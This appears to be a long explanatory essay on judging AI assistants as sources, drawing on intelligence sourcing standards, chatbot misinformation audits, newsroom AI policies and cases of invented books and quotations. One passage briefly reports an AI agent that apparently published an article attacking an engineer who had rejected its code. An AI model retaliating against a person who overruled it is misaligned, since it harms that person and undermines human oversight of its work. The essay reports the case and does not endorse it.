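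Under ICD 206, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The note should cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. Either the text or the note must also contain a source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's quality. It can cover the source's access to the facts, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception.

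ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses all the sources together. It should describe their strengths and weaknesses and identify which sources matter most to the main judgments and which meaningfully support or contradict one another. Identifying how the sources support one another would have been useful in the Curveball case, where several agencies agreed on the basis of one man's claims.

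A descriptor for the dock worker's A5 report might read: "A dock worker with ten years of accurate reporting saw a ship leave at night. He did not see its name." The second sentence explains how a good source could be wrong, which A5 does not. But descriptors take longer to write and read, and nobody can sort a thousand of them at a glance. Two analysts might also mention different weaknesses in the same source.

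ICD 206 requires an agency to keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that may change or disappear, such as an internet post. An AI assistant's answer may also change the next time someone asks, and so may the web pages it cites, so a checker should save both before she writes her description.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 206 covers the sources, but an assessment also has to express how probable its conclusions are. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) illustrates the problem with an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer said there was a new airfield at a certain place and that it was "almost certainly" military. The photographs showed the airfield, but its military purpose was a judgment, and his listeners could only guess what probability "almost certainly" meant.

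Kent tried to attach numbers to such phrases. His attempt did not catch on, but ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, now divides probabilities into seven bands and gives two terms for each.

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
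| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must use one of the two sets of terms. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets, and analysts who mix them must state in the assessment that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The bands are still broad. "Very unlikely" covers both a 5% and a 20% chance of error. For the freelancer with a £500 job at stake, reading the code was worth £20 at 5% but would be worth £80 at 20%.

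ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an event or development, from the analyst's confidence in her judgment. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well she understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. She might also say 50% for a bent coin she has never tossed, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change her estimate.

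Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" might mean that the evidence is thin, or that an attack probably won't happen. ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could instead write: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one source."

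Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences prevents that ambiguity, but it doesn't make them independent. Kelly and colleagues point out that a judgment of 99% leaves very little room for error above it, which is hard to reconcile with low confidence. They also cite a 2023 study by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and non-experts treated probability and confidence as related.

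Arithmetic supports this objection for extreme probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that better evidence would lower her estimate to 60%. Even if it would otherwise raise the estimate to 100%, her estimate today should be no higher than 96%, so she can't consistently give 99% and call it shaky. An estimate of 50% could move a long way in either direction, so stating confidence is most useful for moderate probabilities, where it shows readers how easily the estimate could change.

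### Grading three claims from the SPJ answer

A checker can apply both systems to the example answer about the journalism society's ethics code. She should base every grade on the evidence she found when she traced the claims, regardless of the answer's tone. The letters below grade the sources of that evidence, not the assistant.

| Claim | Main evidence, with its letter | Number for the claim | Written assessment |
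|---|---|---|---|
| 3: 93% of votes favored the revised code | Announcement by SPJ Colorado (B) | 2 | The claim is very likely true. Confidence is moderate, because the announcement comes from within the society and no independent count has confirmed it. |
| 4: The code bars publishing articles drafted by AI | CJR's August article on the draft code (B) | 5 | The claim is unlikely to be true. Confidence is low, because the article describes a draft and the society could have changed it before the vote. |
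| 7: The society wrote its first code in 1926 | The society's own history of its code (B) | 5 | There is almost no chance that the claim is true. Confidence is high, because the society is well placed to know and has little reason to deny writing its own code. |

The B for SPJ Colorado is debatable. A freelancer who has never used its announcements has no record to judge, so under NATO's 2003 standard she would have to write F. The version in the tables above also considers authenticity and competence, which makes B reasonable because the group belongs to the society and could easily learn the result. Either way, a short descriptor would be more informative than the letter.

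For claim 3, the checker can combine the letter and number into B2, because SPJ Colorado reported the 93% figure. She should not write B5 for claim 4, because that would mean a usually reliable source had reported something improbable, whereas CJR reported that the draft contained no such ban. If she wants a complete code, she should grade what CJR did report, that the August draft did not bar articles drafted by AI, as B2. The same applies to claim 7, where the society's history supports a different statement, that it borrowed its 1926 code from the newspaper editors.

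Claims 4 and 7 both get a 5, but the checker should treat them differently. Claim 7 is almost settled, so she can correct it in her notes and move on. The freelancer's decision depends on claim 4, and the written assessment shows that the evidence is weak, so the checker knows she still has to read the approved code.

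## What grade an AI assistant can be given as a source

In the SPJ example, the checker gave letter grades to the publishers of the pages she had read, not to the assistant that wrote the answer. A grade for the assistant could also help her judge how far to trust a claim before tracing it. But people who write sourcing rules disagree about what kind of source an assistant is, and some of their reasons count against grading it.

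### Citing the assistant as a source

American intelligence analysts have to cite AI tools much as they cite other sources. ODNI's standard ICS 206-01, signed in December 2024, applies the rules of ICD 206 to public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers all the intelligence agencies and replaces a 2017 version that was not public. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to an explainer by Pangea Research.

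The standard defines a source as "an originator or discrete parcel of data or information", as quoted in Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* (open-source intelligence). The definition covers a tweet or a database as well as a person. Each source needs a descriptor, and one of the standard's example descriptors is for generative AI. It names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

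A checklist by Zubic in *ICS 206–01* adds the tool's version and settings, the origin of its training data, and measures of performance such as precision and recall. For software that looks for tanks in satellite photographs, precision is the share of the objects it labels as tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of the actual tanks that it finds.

Analysts have to record all this because the same model can give meaningfully different results with a different prompt or different settings. Pangea Research compares the entries to an analyst's notes on a human source. The training data corresponds to the source's access to information, the accuracy rate to their reliability, and the known failures to their limitations.

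The comparison works well for the tank detector, which testers can run on thousands of labeled photographs, but less well for a chatbot. A user can save her prompt and the date and can often find the model's name, but she usually can't find out what texts it was trained on. Even a complete list of those texts wouldn't show which one a particular claim came from, whereas the dock worker can say that he saw the ship from the pier.

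Many companies resell data that they did not collect. Under another rule in ICS 206-01, an analyst who uses such data should cite who created or owns the original, where it is hosted, and what the company changed. An assistant that summarizes a web page resembles these companies, and a user can meet the rule by citing the page. If the assistant answers from training, the user has no original to cite.

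### Judging only the claims

In *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, DeLaCerda (2024), an Air Force lawyer, argues that language models are too complex for anyone to trace generated text back to its sources. If he is right, a single letter grade for an assistant would mean little, because one claim may come from an excellent reference book and the next from a forum post or a guess, and the reader can't tell which. It would then make more sense to give the assistant no letter and judge each claim by outside evidence.

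DeLaCerda wants writers to cite an AI tool, but mainly as a disclosure. A document written with AI would carry a notice, and a person would certify its accuracy. Each generated passage would have its own citation, which could also list outside sources that support the passage. If the writer can't find an outside source, he should leave the passage out. DeLaCerda makes an exception for tools that only lead the writer to a separate source he can verify, as a search engine does. The Modern Language Association's 2023 advice, which UBC Library summarizes, is similar. Writers should cite the tool and vet any sources it cites, but not treat it as an author.

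The two approaches often lead to the same result. For claim 3, about the 93% vote, the checker found SPJ Colorado's announcement. Under DeLaCerda's exception, she could cite the announcement and leave out the assistant. An analyst following ICS 206-01 would also record the assistant if its output had gone into her report, but the announcement would still be the evidence.

The two approaches differ when DeLaCerda finds nothing to support a claim. Suppose the assistant had added that the ethics committee met in March to discuss the changes, and no page mentioned such a meeting. DeLaCerda would drop the claim, while someone who treats the assistant as a source could pass it on with a low grade and a note of where it came from. DeLaCerda's rule is better for anything published, since readers can do very little with a chatbot's unsupported claim.

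However, his rule doesn't help anyone decide which claims to check. If an agency has a model summarize 3,000 reports, nobody will verify every sentence. The agency needs some estimate of p, the chance that a claim is wrong, and the model's past error rate is an obvious place to start. A user with ten claims and time to check two needs the same kind of estimate. An assistant's letter grade is therefore most useful for choosing what to check. Once the checker has read the approved code, the assistant's record should hardly affect her view of what the code contains.

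### Does an assistant have a record?

A source's letter grade depends on its past reports. A dock worker who has been right for ten years is still the same person, but an assistant can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. Even a single model can do well under some conditions and badly under others.

ChatGPT's accuracy can differ between versions. *AI Chatbot Showdown in News Fact Checking* (Lamprou and Marmouta, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Caramancion that tested chatbots on items already assessed by the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes. ChatGPT judged 71% of the items correctly with GPT-4 and 62% with the older GPT-3.5. A user who knew only that she was using "ChatGPT" would not have known which figure applied.

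Old results can also mislead people about current models. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (June 2024) reported on a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sites. NewsGuard put 57 prompts to each of ten chatbots about false stories from a network run by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. According to a breakdown posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 answers contained explicit disinformation and 29 more repeated the false claim with a disclaimer, for a total of 32%. In a 2026 test of different falsehoods, chatbots mostly pushed back. The two tests used different questions, so they can't be used to calculate an improvement, but it would be unwise to grade a current chatbot on the 2024 results.

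A chatbot that can search may find a correction newer than its training data, but it may also find fresh propaganda. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives the example of the Pravda Network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. A chatbot's record with search off therefore doesn't show how reliable it is with search on, or vice versa. Specialized tools may also differ from general ones. DeLaCerda cites two Stanford studies from 2024. In one, four popular models made things up more than half the time when asked legal questions. In the other, two legal research tools designed to avoid this still did it in 17% to 33% of cases. The studies may have used questions of different difficulty, so the gap is only suggestive.

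NewsGuard varies the wording of its prompts. Some imitate an innocent user, some a user who already believes the claim, and some a propagandist who wants help spreading it. A combined score depends on the mix, and the results for innocent prompts are the most relevant to an ordinary user. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots were also vulnerable to gradual, sympathetic or manipulated questioning. Vykopal and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources barely differed between believers' prompts and fact-checkers' prompts. Wording may affect whether a chatbot accepts a false premise more than it affects which sources the chatbot cites, but these studies don't establish this.

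Lamprou and Marmouta tested chatbots on false stories from Greek media, partly because most earlier research had used English. They found that accuracy varied between chatbots and between kinds of story, and that the chatbots had particular trouble with complex or AI-generated material. An overall percentage would have hidden those weaknesses. A chatbot's good record on American politics in English is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge Greek stories, and even weaker evidence of how well it will judge a doctored photograph.

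An assistant that knows a subject well may still be wrong about what happened this morning, because few reliable pages exist yet and the model's training may have ended months ago. Tests take time to design and grade, so the events they cover are usually at least a few weeks old when the results come out.

Even when all these conditions are the same, an assistant may answer the same question differently on different days, which is why Full Fact repeated its questions daily. This matters less for a grade, because an error rate can average over the variation. But a user who saw a correct answer yesterday may get a wrong one today.

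### What the 2026 tests show

Three tests from 2026 show how much the result depends on the questions.

Full Fact's benchmark, which repeated 22 questions daily for ten weeks, comes nearest to measuring ordinary factual accuracy. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. The graders did find outdated answers, confusion about which part of the United Kingdom a rule covered, and inconsistent crediting of sources, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

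Asking the same questions daily measures consistency well, but it doesn't make up for having few questions. Seventy correct answers about voter ID are very little evidence about pensions, even if they are good evidence about voter ID. If a chatbot answered all 22 questions correctly every day, and the questions were a random sample of what British users ask, its true error rate could still be as high as about 13%, by the usual 95% standard.

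A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026), published on August 28, was less favorable. The charity asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and claims about wars and royal fallings-out. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. The chatbots may have had little information to draw on before the articles appeared, but the later failures suggest that they didn't find or use the corrections. Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, so the results don't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions. They do suggest that the benchmark's good results on civic topics shouldn't be assumed to hold for viral images.

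Two days later, NPR published the test it had run with NewsGuard, in which the chatbots did well. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the testers put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, but Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot spotted the false premise. The AI summaries above search results did less well, but even they challenged the falsehoods most of the time, according to Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

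The questions in this test favored chatbots over search engines in one respect. A chatbot can dispute a question's premise, for example by replying that Ukraine did not bomb the monastery, while an ordinary search engine can only list pages that match the words in the question. A reader who opened several of those pages might still learn what had happened. The comparison between chatbots and AI summaries is fairer, because both write an answer. It suggests that a company's summaries and its chatbot should have separate grades, even if similar models produce them.

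Tests like these pick questions that are likely to mislead, but their error rates may not be a worst case. A chatbot may find a falsehood that fact-checkers have already debunked easier than an obscure question about local planning rules. The bigger problem is that the rate applies to a kind of question many people seldom ask. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions about state propaganda and 3% of all others. If one question in 200 concerns propaganda, its overall error rate is 3.1%, so the propaganda test has almost no bearing on how far a typical user can trust it. The 30% rate is the relevant one for an analyst who studies Russian influence campaigns all day.

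Tests made up only of false claims have another weakness, because a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score. To decide how much weight to give a chatbot's confirmation, a checker needs to know how often it confirms true claims and how often it confirms false ones. Bayes' theorem requires the same two figures for a human source.

Refusals complicate the scores too. In NewsGuard's 2024 test, 389 of the 570 answers contained no misinformation, but 144 of these were refusals. Misinformation appeared in 32% of all the answers and 42% of the 426 that addressed the claim. The 32% figure is a fair estimate of how often a question led to a false answer, since a refusal doesn't mislead anyone. The 42% figure is more useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it.

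### A separate grade for each version and subject

These results suggest giving an assistant a separate letter for each version and broad subject, with a note of whether search was on and which language the testers used. Each letter would have an expiry date, and an assistant would get an F, for "cannot be judged", on any subject without a suitable test.

Giving a separate letter for each subject would also help with human sources, whose reliability varies by subject too. Giving each version its own letter would stop a developer from advertising last year's score for this year's model. The assistant in the SPJ example should get an F unless somebody has tested the same version on journalism's ethics codes.

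The main objection is the amount of testing required. Ten assistants, with search on and off, in 20 subjects and five languages, would need 2,000 letter grades. At 100 questions per grade, somebody would have to mark 200,000 answers, and much of that work would be out of date after the next round of releases. In practice, nearly every grade would be an F, meaning that reliability cannot be judged.

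But letters don't need to be very precise to be useful. If an assistant gets 5 of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate on similar questions is probably between 2% and 11%. The freelancer would make the same decisions at either end of that range, because reading the code is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1.25% for the £500 job and above 12.5% for the £50 job. Grading an assistant on a few broad subjects would therefore be enough for most purposes, and an organization could start with the questions its own staff ask most often.

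An expiry date alone isn't enough for a letter grade, because a developer can update a model a week after the test. The grade should lapse when the version changes or the date arrives, whichever comes first, but this works only if users can see the version. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* describes a US law that requires standards for tracking linked systems when AI models change. An agency with a list of these systems would know which grades to withdraw.

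Test questions also become less useful over time. Full Fact published its questions and model answers so that anyone can judge whether the grading was fair. But the next generation of models may learn the answers in training, and a developer could prepare its models for the questions. Testers could publish some questions, keep others secret, and replace the published ones for each round of testing. They should also be independent of the developers. Full Fact argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework", and this is especially true of a letter grade that customers might use to choose between products.

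### Turning a test result into a letter

A NewsGuard audit from August 2026 shows how the conversion would work. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, which is a success rate of 47%.

The Admiralty Code defines its letter grades in words rather than percentages. A source that is right 47% of the time is "not usually reliable", which is a D. An E, for a source with a record of bad information, would also be defensible, but these chatbots did debunk nearly half of the claims.

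The D is a reasonable estimate, but she should have low confidence in it because the test used only ten claims. If the chatbots tended to succeed or fail on the same claims, testing seven of them adds little to testing one, and the test provides roughly as much evidence as ten answers. The true success rate on similar claims could then be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

| Part of the record | Entry |
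|---|---|
| Source | Seven Chinese chatbots as a group, in the versions that NewsGuard tested |
| Subject | Claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts have promoted |
| Letter | D, with low confidence |
| Basis | Ten false claims, which the chatbots failed to debunk 53% of the time |
| Not covered | True claims, other subjects, and differences between the seven |
| Expiry | When a developer replaces its model, or February 13, 2027 at the latest |

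The six-month limit is arbitrary, and a shorter one would be safer for products that change often. The letter grade also describes the seven chatbots as a group. Their average of 47% could include one chatbot at 20% and another at 80%, so a company considering one of them should get that chatbot's own score and use F until it does. For chemistry or tax law, all seven get an F on this evidence.

The letter grade is of limited use by itself, and a sentence describing the test behind it would be more useful to a reader. Suppose she thinks a pro-China claim has a 50% chance of being true, and one of these chatbots confirms it. If such chatbots confirm 95% of true claims on the subject, which is a guess, and every failure to debunk a claim counts as confirming it, the chance that the claim is true rises only to 64%. If the chatbot rejects the claim instead, the chance falls to about 10%. Its denials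 are therefore much better evidence than its confirmations, which a D alone would not show.

### Measuring an assistant as an analyst

Letter grades are for sources that report facts. Assistants also do an analyst's work when they summarize evidence and draw conclusions from it, and ODNI has separate standards for that work in ICD 203. Some people in American intelligence have asked whether a model's output could meet those standards.

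*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center by a US government intelligence analyst, examines what an AI tool would have to do to satisfy two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, and the other requires them to consider alternative explanations.

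He uses the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the driver went through stop lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. An AI tool should present these facts before it calls the driving "evasive". If it suggests that the suspect was trying to lose the team, it should cite a source on what such behavior looks like, so the analyst can decide whether the source fits the case. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why that was less convincing.

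McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do this. He recommends an experiment but doesn't report any results. Several of his requirements would be straightforward to measure:

- Open the cited documents and count how many support the statements attached to them.
- Compare every quotation with the original, word for word.
- Give the tool a new report that undermines its conclusion, and see whether the conclusion changes.
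- Have analysts mark each sentence as fact, assumption or judgment, without seeing how the tool labeled it, and count the disagreements.

The last two matter most because citation tests already cover much of the rest. A summary can quote every document accurately and still present a guess as a finding.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how anyone could verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. It points out that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs and may fabricate sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same. It doesn't propose a method. Traceability is the easiest of the three to test. Objectivity has no set of correct answers to check against, but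 testers could give a model the same evidence about two rival governments with the names swapped and see whether its conclusions changed.

*CyberThreat-Eval* comes closer to a measurement. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, Chen and colleagues based the test on the work of cyber threat analysts. Models sorted 488 articles by relevance, searched 55 web addresses for further evidence, and drafted reports. Analysts' criteria included factual accuracy, complete attribution and appropriate confidence. According to the survey, good scores on structured tests did not predict good performance on this more open-ended work. A letter grade based on short factual questions therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model's 20-page assessment is reliable.

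The scores in *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) also call for some caution. According to an appendix, GPT-4o, a language model, graded some of the written content for accuracy, clarity, attribution and other qualities. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Analysts could regrade a sample to see how much this bias affected the scores.

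Even excellent scores for a model would not settle who is responsible for the assessment. McMahon wants ODNI to amend ICD 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must still rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. Under his amendment, an analyst could use a model's record to decide how closely to check its draft, but could not cite that record as a reason for believing the conclusion.

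## Deciding whether to use a claim, and how to word it

After grading a claim, the checker has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a local reporter asks an assistant about traffic, and it tells her that the council has closed Mill Bridge. She has five choices.

| Choice | When it fits | What she writes |
|---|---|---|
| State it as fact | She has seen the closure herself, or has good independent confirmation | "The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday." |
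| Attribute it | Someone in a position to know has said so, and she hasn't confirmed it | "The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday, its highways department said." |
| State it with a doubt | The evidence conflicts, but readers need to know now | "Mill Bridge may be closed. Police announced a closure, but the council's website lists the bridge as open." |
| Hold it | She can still make a check that would settle it | Nothing yet. She phones the council. |
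| Drop it | She has found no support, or readers don't need it | Nothing |

A doubt is useful only if readers can see the reason for it. Readers of "The bridge is reportedly closed" learn that somebody said so, but not who said it or why the reporter is unsure.

The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 30% chance that the tap water is contaminated is worth publishing, with the uncertainty stated, because readers can easily boil their water. If the claim is that a named councillor took a bribe, the same 30% chance is a reason to keep investigating before publishing.

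### What attribution tells the reader

AP requires its journalists to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. The attribution goes just before or after the first reference to the information, in the same sentence. If later paragraphs give more details from the same source, the writer repeats the attribution unless the source is perfectly clear from context.

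Attribution tells readers who vouches for each statement. A news organization vouches for anything it publishes without attribution. If a sentence ends with "the mayor said", the organization vouches only that she said it, and readers can consider how she would know and what she stands to gain. They can also ask her about the statement, and she will have to answer for it if it is wrong.

Attribution doesn't make a false claim harmless, because many readers will remember the claim and forget who made it. If the reporter has evidence that the mayor is wrong, she needs to include it.

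"According to the chatbot" gives readers hardly any of this help, because a chatbot can't reliably explain how it arrived at a claim and can't be held responsible for a mistake. The phrase can also hide a better source. If the chatbot took the bridge closure from a council notice, the reporter should read the notice and attribute the claim to the council.

AP allows material from an anonymous source only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the report and is unavailable on any other terms. The source must also be reliable and in a position to have accurate information. A chatbot was never in a position to see the bridge, and anything true it says about the closure should be available from someone who was. AP also asks reporters to describe an anonymous source as specifically as possible, such as "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions". An equally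 honest description of a chatbot answering from memory would be "a program trained on texts that its developer has not listed", which gives readers no reason to believe the chatbot.

A reporter can use an assistant's claim as a tip, like information that a source gives off the record. AP does not let reporters publish off-the-record information, but they can take it to other sources and try to get it on the record. A reporter who publishes an assistant's claim with no check and no attribution is instead treating the assistant as a source on "deep background", AP's term for information that reporters may use without attributing it to anyone. The news organization is then vouching for the claim.

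A reporter should name the chatbot when its answer is itself the news, as in a story about an assistant that misled voters. The reporter should then give the product, the date and the question, and save the answer. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports similar advice in the 2026 edition of AP's style guide, which says writers who use the term "AI agents" should explain what the technology is doing in that case.

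### What newsroom AI policies require

AP's first standards for generative AI, which Poynter reported on August 16, 2023, required staff to treat any output as "unvetted source material". Barrett explained in *Standards around generative AI* that journalists had to apply their editorial judgment and AP's sourcing standards before using any of it. They also had to take care that material from other organizations was free of AI-generated content. They could not use material if they had any doubt about its authenticity.

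AP has since loosened its rules on what AI may do. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later version that allowed trials such as translating AP stories into Spanish, with a journalist doing the initial work and the final edit. By July 2026, staff could use AI for early-stage research, document summaries, transcription and headlines, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which briefly summarizes another site's report. AI could not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgment, and a journalist had to review every output. In October, White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) listed an AP announcement of updated standards. Anyone who quotes the "unvetted source material" rule should therefore say that it dates from 2023.

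The BBC mostly extends its existing rules to AI. Its *Guidance* (2025), updated on June 23, 2025, applies the BBC's Editorial Guidelines wherever staff use AI to create, present or distribute content. The accuracy section of those guidelines, *Section 3*, requires a senior editorial figure to be responsible for each deployment and its continuing use. The BBC also publishes advice on disclosure (BBC, 2026), which it updated on May 5, 2026, and describes as still evolving. One version of that advice requires a direct label when AI use could materially mislead the audience.

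Newsrooms disagree about whether staff may use AI for research. According to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, when BBC executives introduced one set of instructions, they stressed that staff must not use generative AI for factual research or news stories. GroundUp, a South African news site, allows research with AI and lets editors use it to help with fact-checking. But GroundUp's *Our AI Policy* (2026), updated on October 23, states that "AI is not a source" and that writers must support every statement of fact with primary or original sources. This rule seems more useful than a ban on using AI for research, because it requires evidence for the published claim however the writer found that claim.

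Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency AFP, told Chen on November 7 that AI may assist the agency's journalism but may not generate its content (*Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*, Chen, 2026). Even when software indicates that a video is a deepfake, a journalist has to make the final judgment.

Chatbots that answer readers directly can't meet a rule that a person must review everything before readers see it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes an exception for them if they have clear safeguards, they rely on verified material and the editorial team monitors them regularly. Monitoring can find a pattern of errors, but only after some readers have seen them.

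These policies usually leave the choice between the five options to the journalist. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research on the subject, found that newsroom policies on new technologies tend to emphasize principles and values and often lack practical guidance. It also notes that newsrooms may have improved their policies since the research appeared.

### The reading list with invented books

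In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, though the authors were real. One entry described *Tidewater Dreams*, a nonexistent novel it attributed to Isabel Allende.

A freelance writer had compiled the list with an AI tool and had not checked its output. King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, distributed the list in a summer supplement. The Sun-Times printed the supplement, which its newsroom had neither written nor approved. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried it too, so a reader who compared the two newspapers would have found that they agreed.

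The first thing to check about any citation is whether the cited work exists, and that check would have caught the error. Looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue or on publishers' websites takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. Confirming only the authors' names would have missed the problem. So would judging whether the descriptions seemed plausible, because the invented plots sounded like books these authors might write.

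AP's 2023 rule about material from other organizations covers cases like this. The newspaper could have asked King Features who had checked the supplement, or looked up a few titles itself. Two-thirds of the titles were invented, so a random sample of three would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one fake.

### The invented quotations

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then apparently published an article attacking him. Futurism recounts that the Ars Technica story attributed several quotations to Shambaugh, who pointed out that he had never said them.

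Ars Technica took the story down two days after publishing it and put an apology in its place, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In the apology, *Editor’s Note* (2026), the site confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and said it had reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. Futurism later confirmed that Ars had fired the senior AI reporter who co-wrote the story.

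Comparing each quotation with its original would have caught this error. If the words were supposed to come from something Shambaugh had published, searching that text would have turned up no match. If they were supposed to come from an interview, an editor could have asked for the notes or the recording. Calling Shambaugh would also have worked, since he could recognize the mistake without looking anything up.

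Ars already had a written policy requiring staff to label AI-generated material clearly. A label would have shown readers where the words came from, but it wouldn't have corrected the false attribution to Shambaugh.

The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, names ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code as the systems involved. But the entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and Ars's apology refers only to "an AI tool". For most purposes, a writer can leave the names out, because the lesson about quotations is the same whichever tool produced them. If she needs the names, she should look for the reporter's own account and leave them out until she finds it.

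### What corrections do

A correction helps people who come to the story later. Ars put its apology at the original story's address, so anyone who follows an old link finds the retraction instead of the false quotations. But copies may survive elsewhere, and people who read the story on the first day may still remember what it said.

A good correction also explains what went wrong. Readers learn little from "An earlier version of this story contained an error." Other editors can learn what to look for from Ars's explanation that an AI tool had invented quotations, and readers can learn which parts of similar stories to doubt. Corrections can also contribute to a publisher's record, but counting them is a poor way to grade the publisher, because a newspaper that has printed none for a year may be very accurate or may not admit its mistakes.

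Finally, corrections bring consequences for people who could have prevented the errors. Ars had to apologize in public, and a reporter lost his job. Newsroom policies keep people accountable even when AI made the mistake. GroundUp, for example, holds its journalists and editors ethically and legally responsible for any mistake AI makes. In Britain, the press regulator IPSO applies its accuracy rules to all published content, whatever tools helped create it, according to Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*.

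### Correcting an answer that one person saw

The false quotations in the Ars story were discovered because Ars published them and Shambaugh read them. If an assistant had given a user the same quotations in a private chat, Shambaugh would never have seen them, and the user might have believed them for years.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are public records of AI errors. The database's entry on the Ars case links to Ars's apology and to news articles such as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Both records are useful for studying how errors happen, but an entry built from news coverage depends on someone having noticed the error and written about it, which will never happen for most wrong answers in private chats.

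Many assistants also have a button for reporting a bad answer. Suppose one user in 20 notices a certain kind of false claim, and one in 10 of those reports it. If the assistant gives 10,000 users the same false claim, the developer will receive about 50 reports of the same mistake. If it gives each user a different false claim, the developer will still receive about 50 reports, but each will be about a different claim, and the other 9,950 claims will go unreported. Reports are therefore more useful for finding mistakes that a model repeats than for finding its one-off guesses, so they complement repeated sampling, which is better at exposing guesses.

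To match a newspaper's corrections column, an AI developer would need to do more than collect reports of errors. For each confirmed error, it could publish the question, the model version, the false claim and the evidence against it. It could also state whether the model had relied on training, misread a page or repeated a page's error. Asking every later version the same question would show whether the error had returned.

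Reaching the people who had already seen the error would be harder. A developer that stores conversations could search them for the same claim and notify the users who saw it. But this would mean going through private chats, and the search would miss deleted conversations and versions of the claim that were worded differently. Notices would make most sense for serious errors, such as telling many people the wrong dose of a drug.

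Consequences for errors are the hardest part to reproduce. A developer that published every confirmed error would look worse than a rival that published none, so it would have a reason to confirm as few as possible. Courts can hold a company liable, as in the Air Canada case, but only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. A news organization with its own chatbot is better placed because it already has a reputation for accuracy to protect and a corrections page, where it could list the chatbot's errors alongside its reporters' errors.

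If a user has put an assistant's false claim into a report or an email, she can correct it and tell the people who received it. Keeping a short list of such errors, with the subject and the model version, will also help her judge which of the assistant's future claims to check.

### Wording three claims from the SPJ answer

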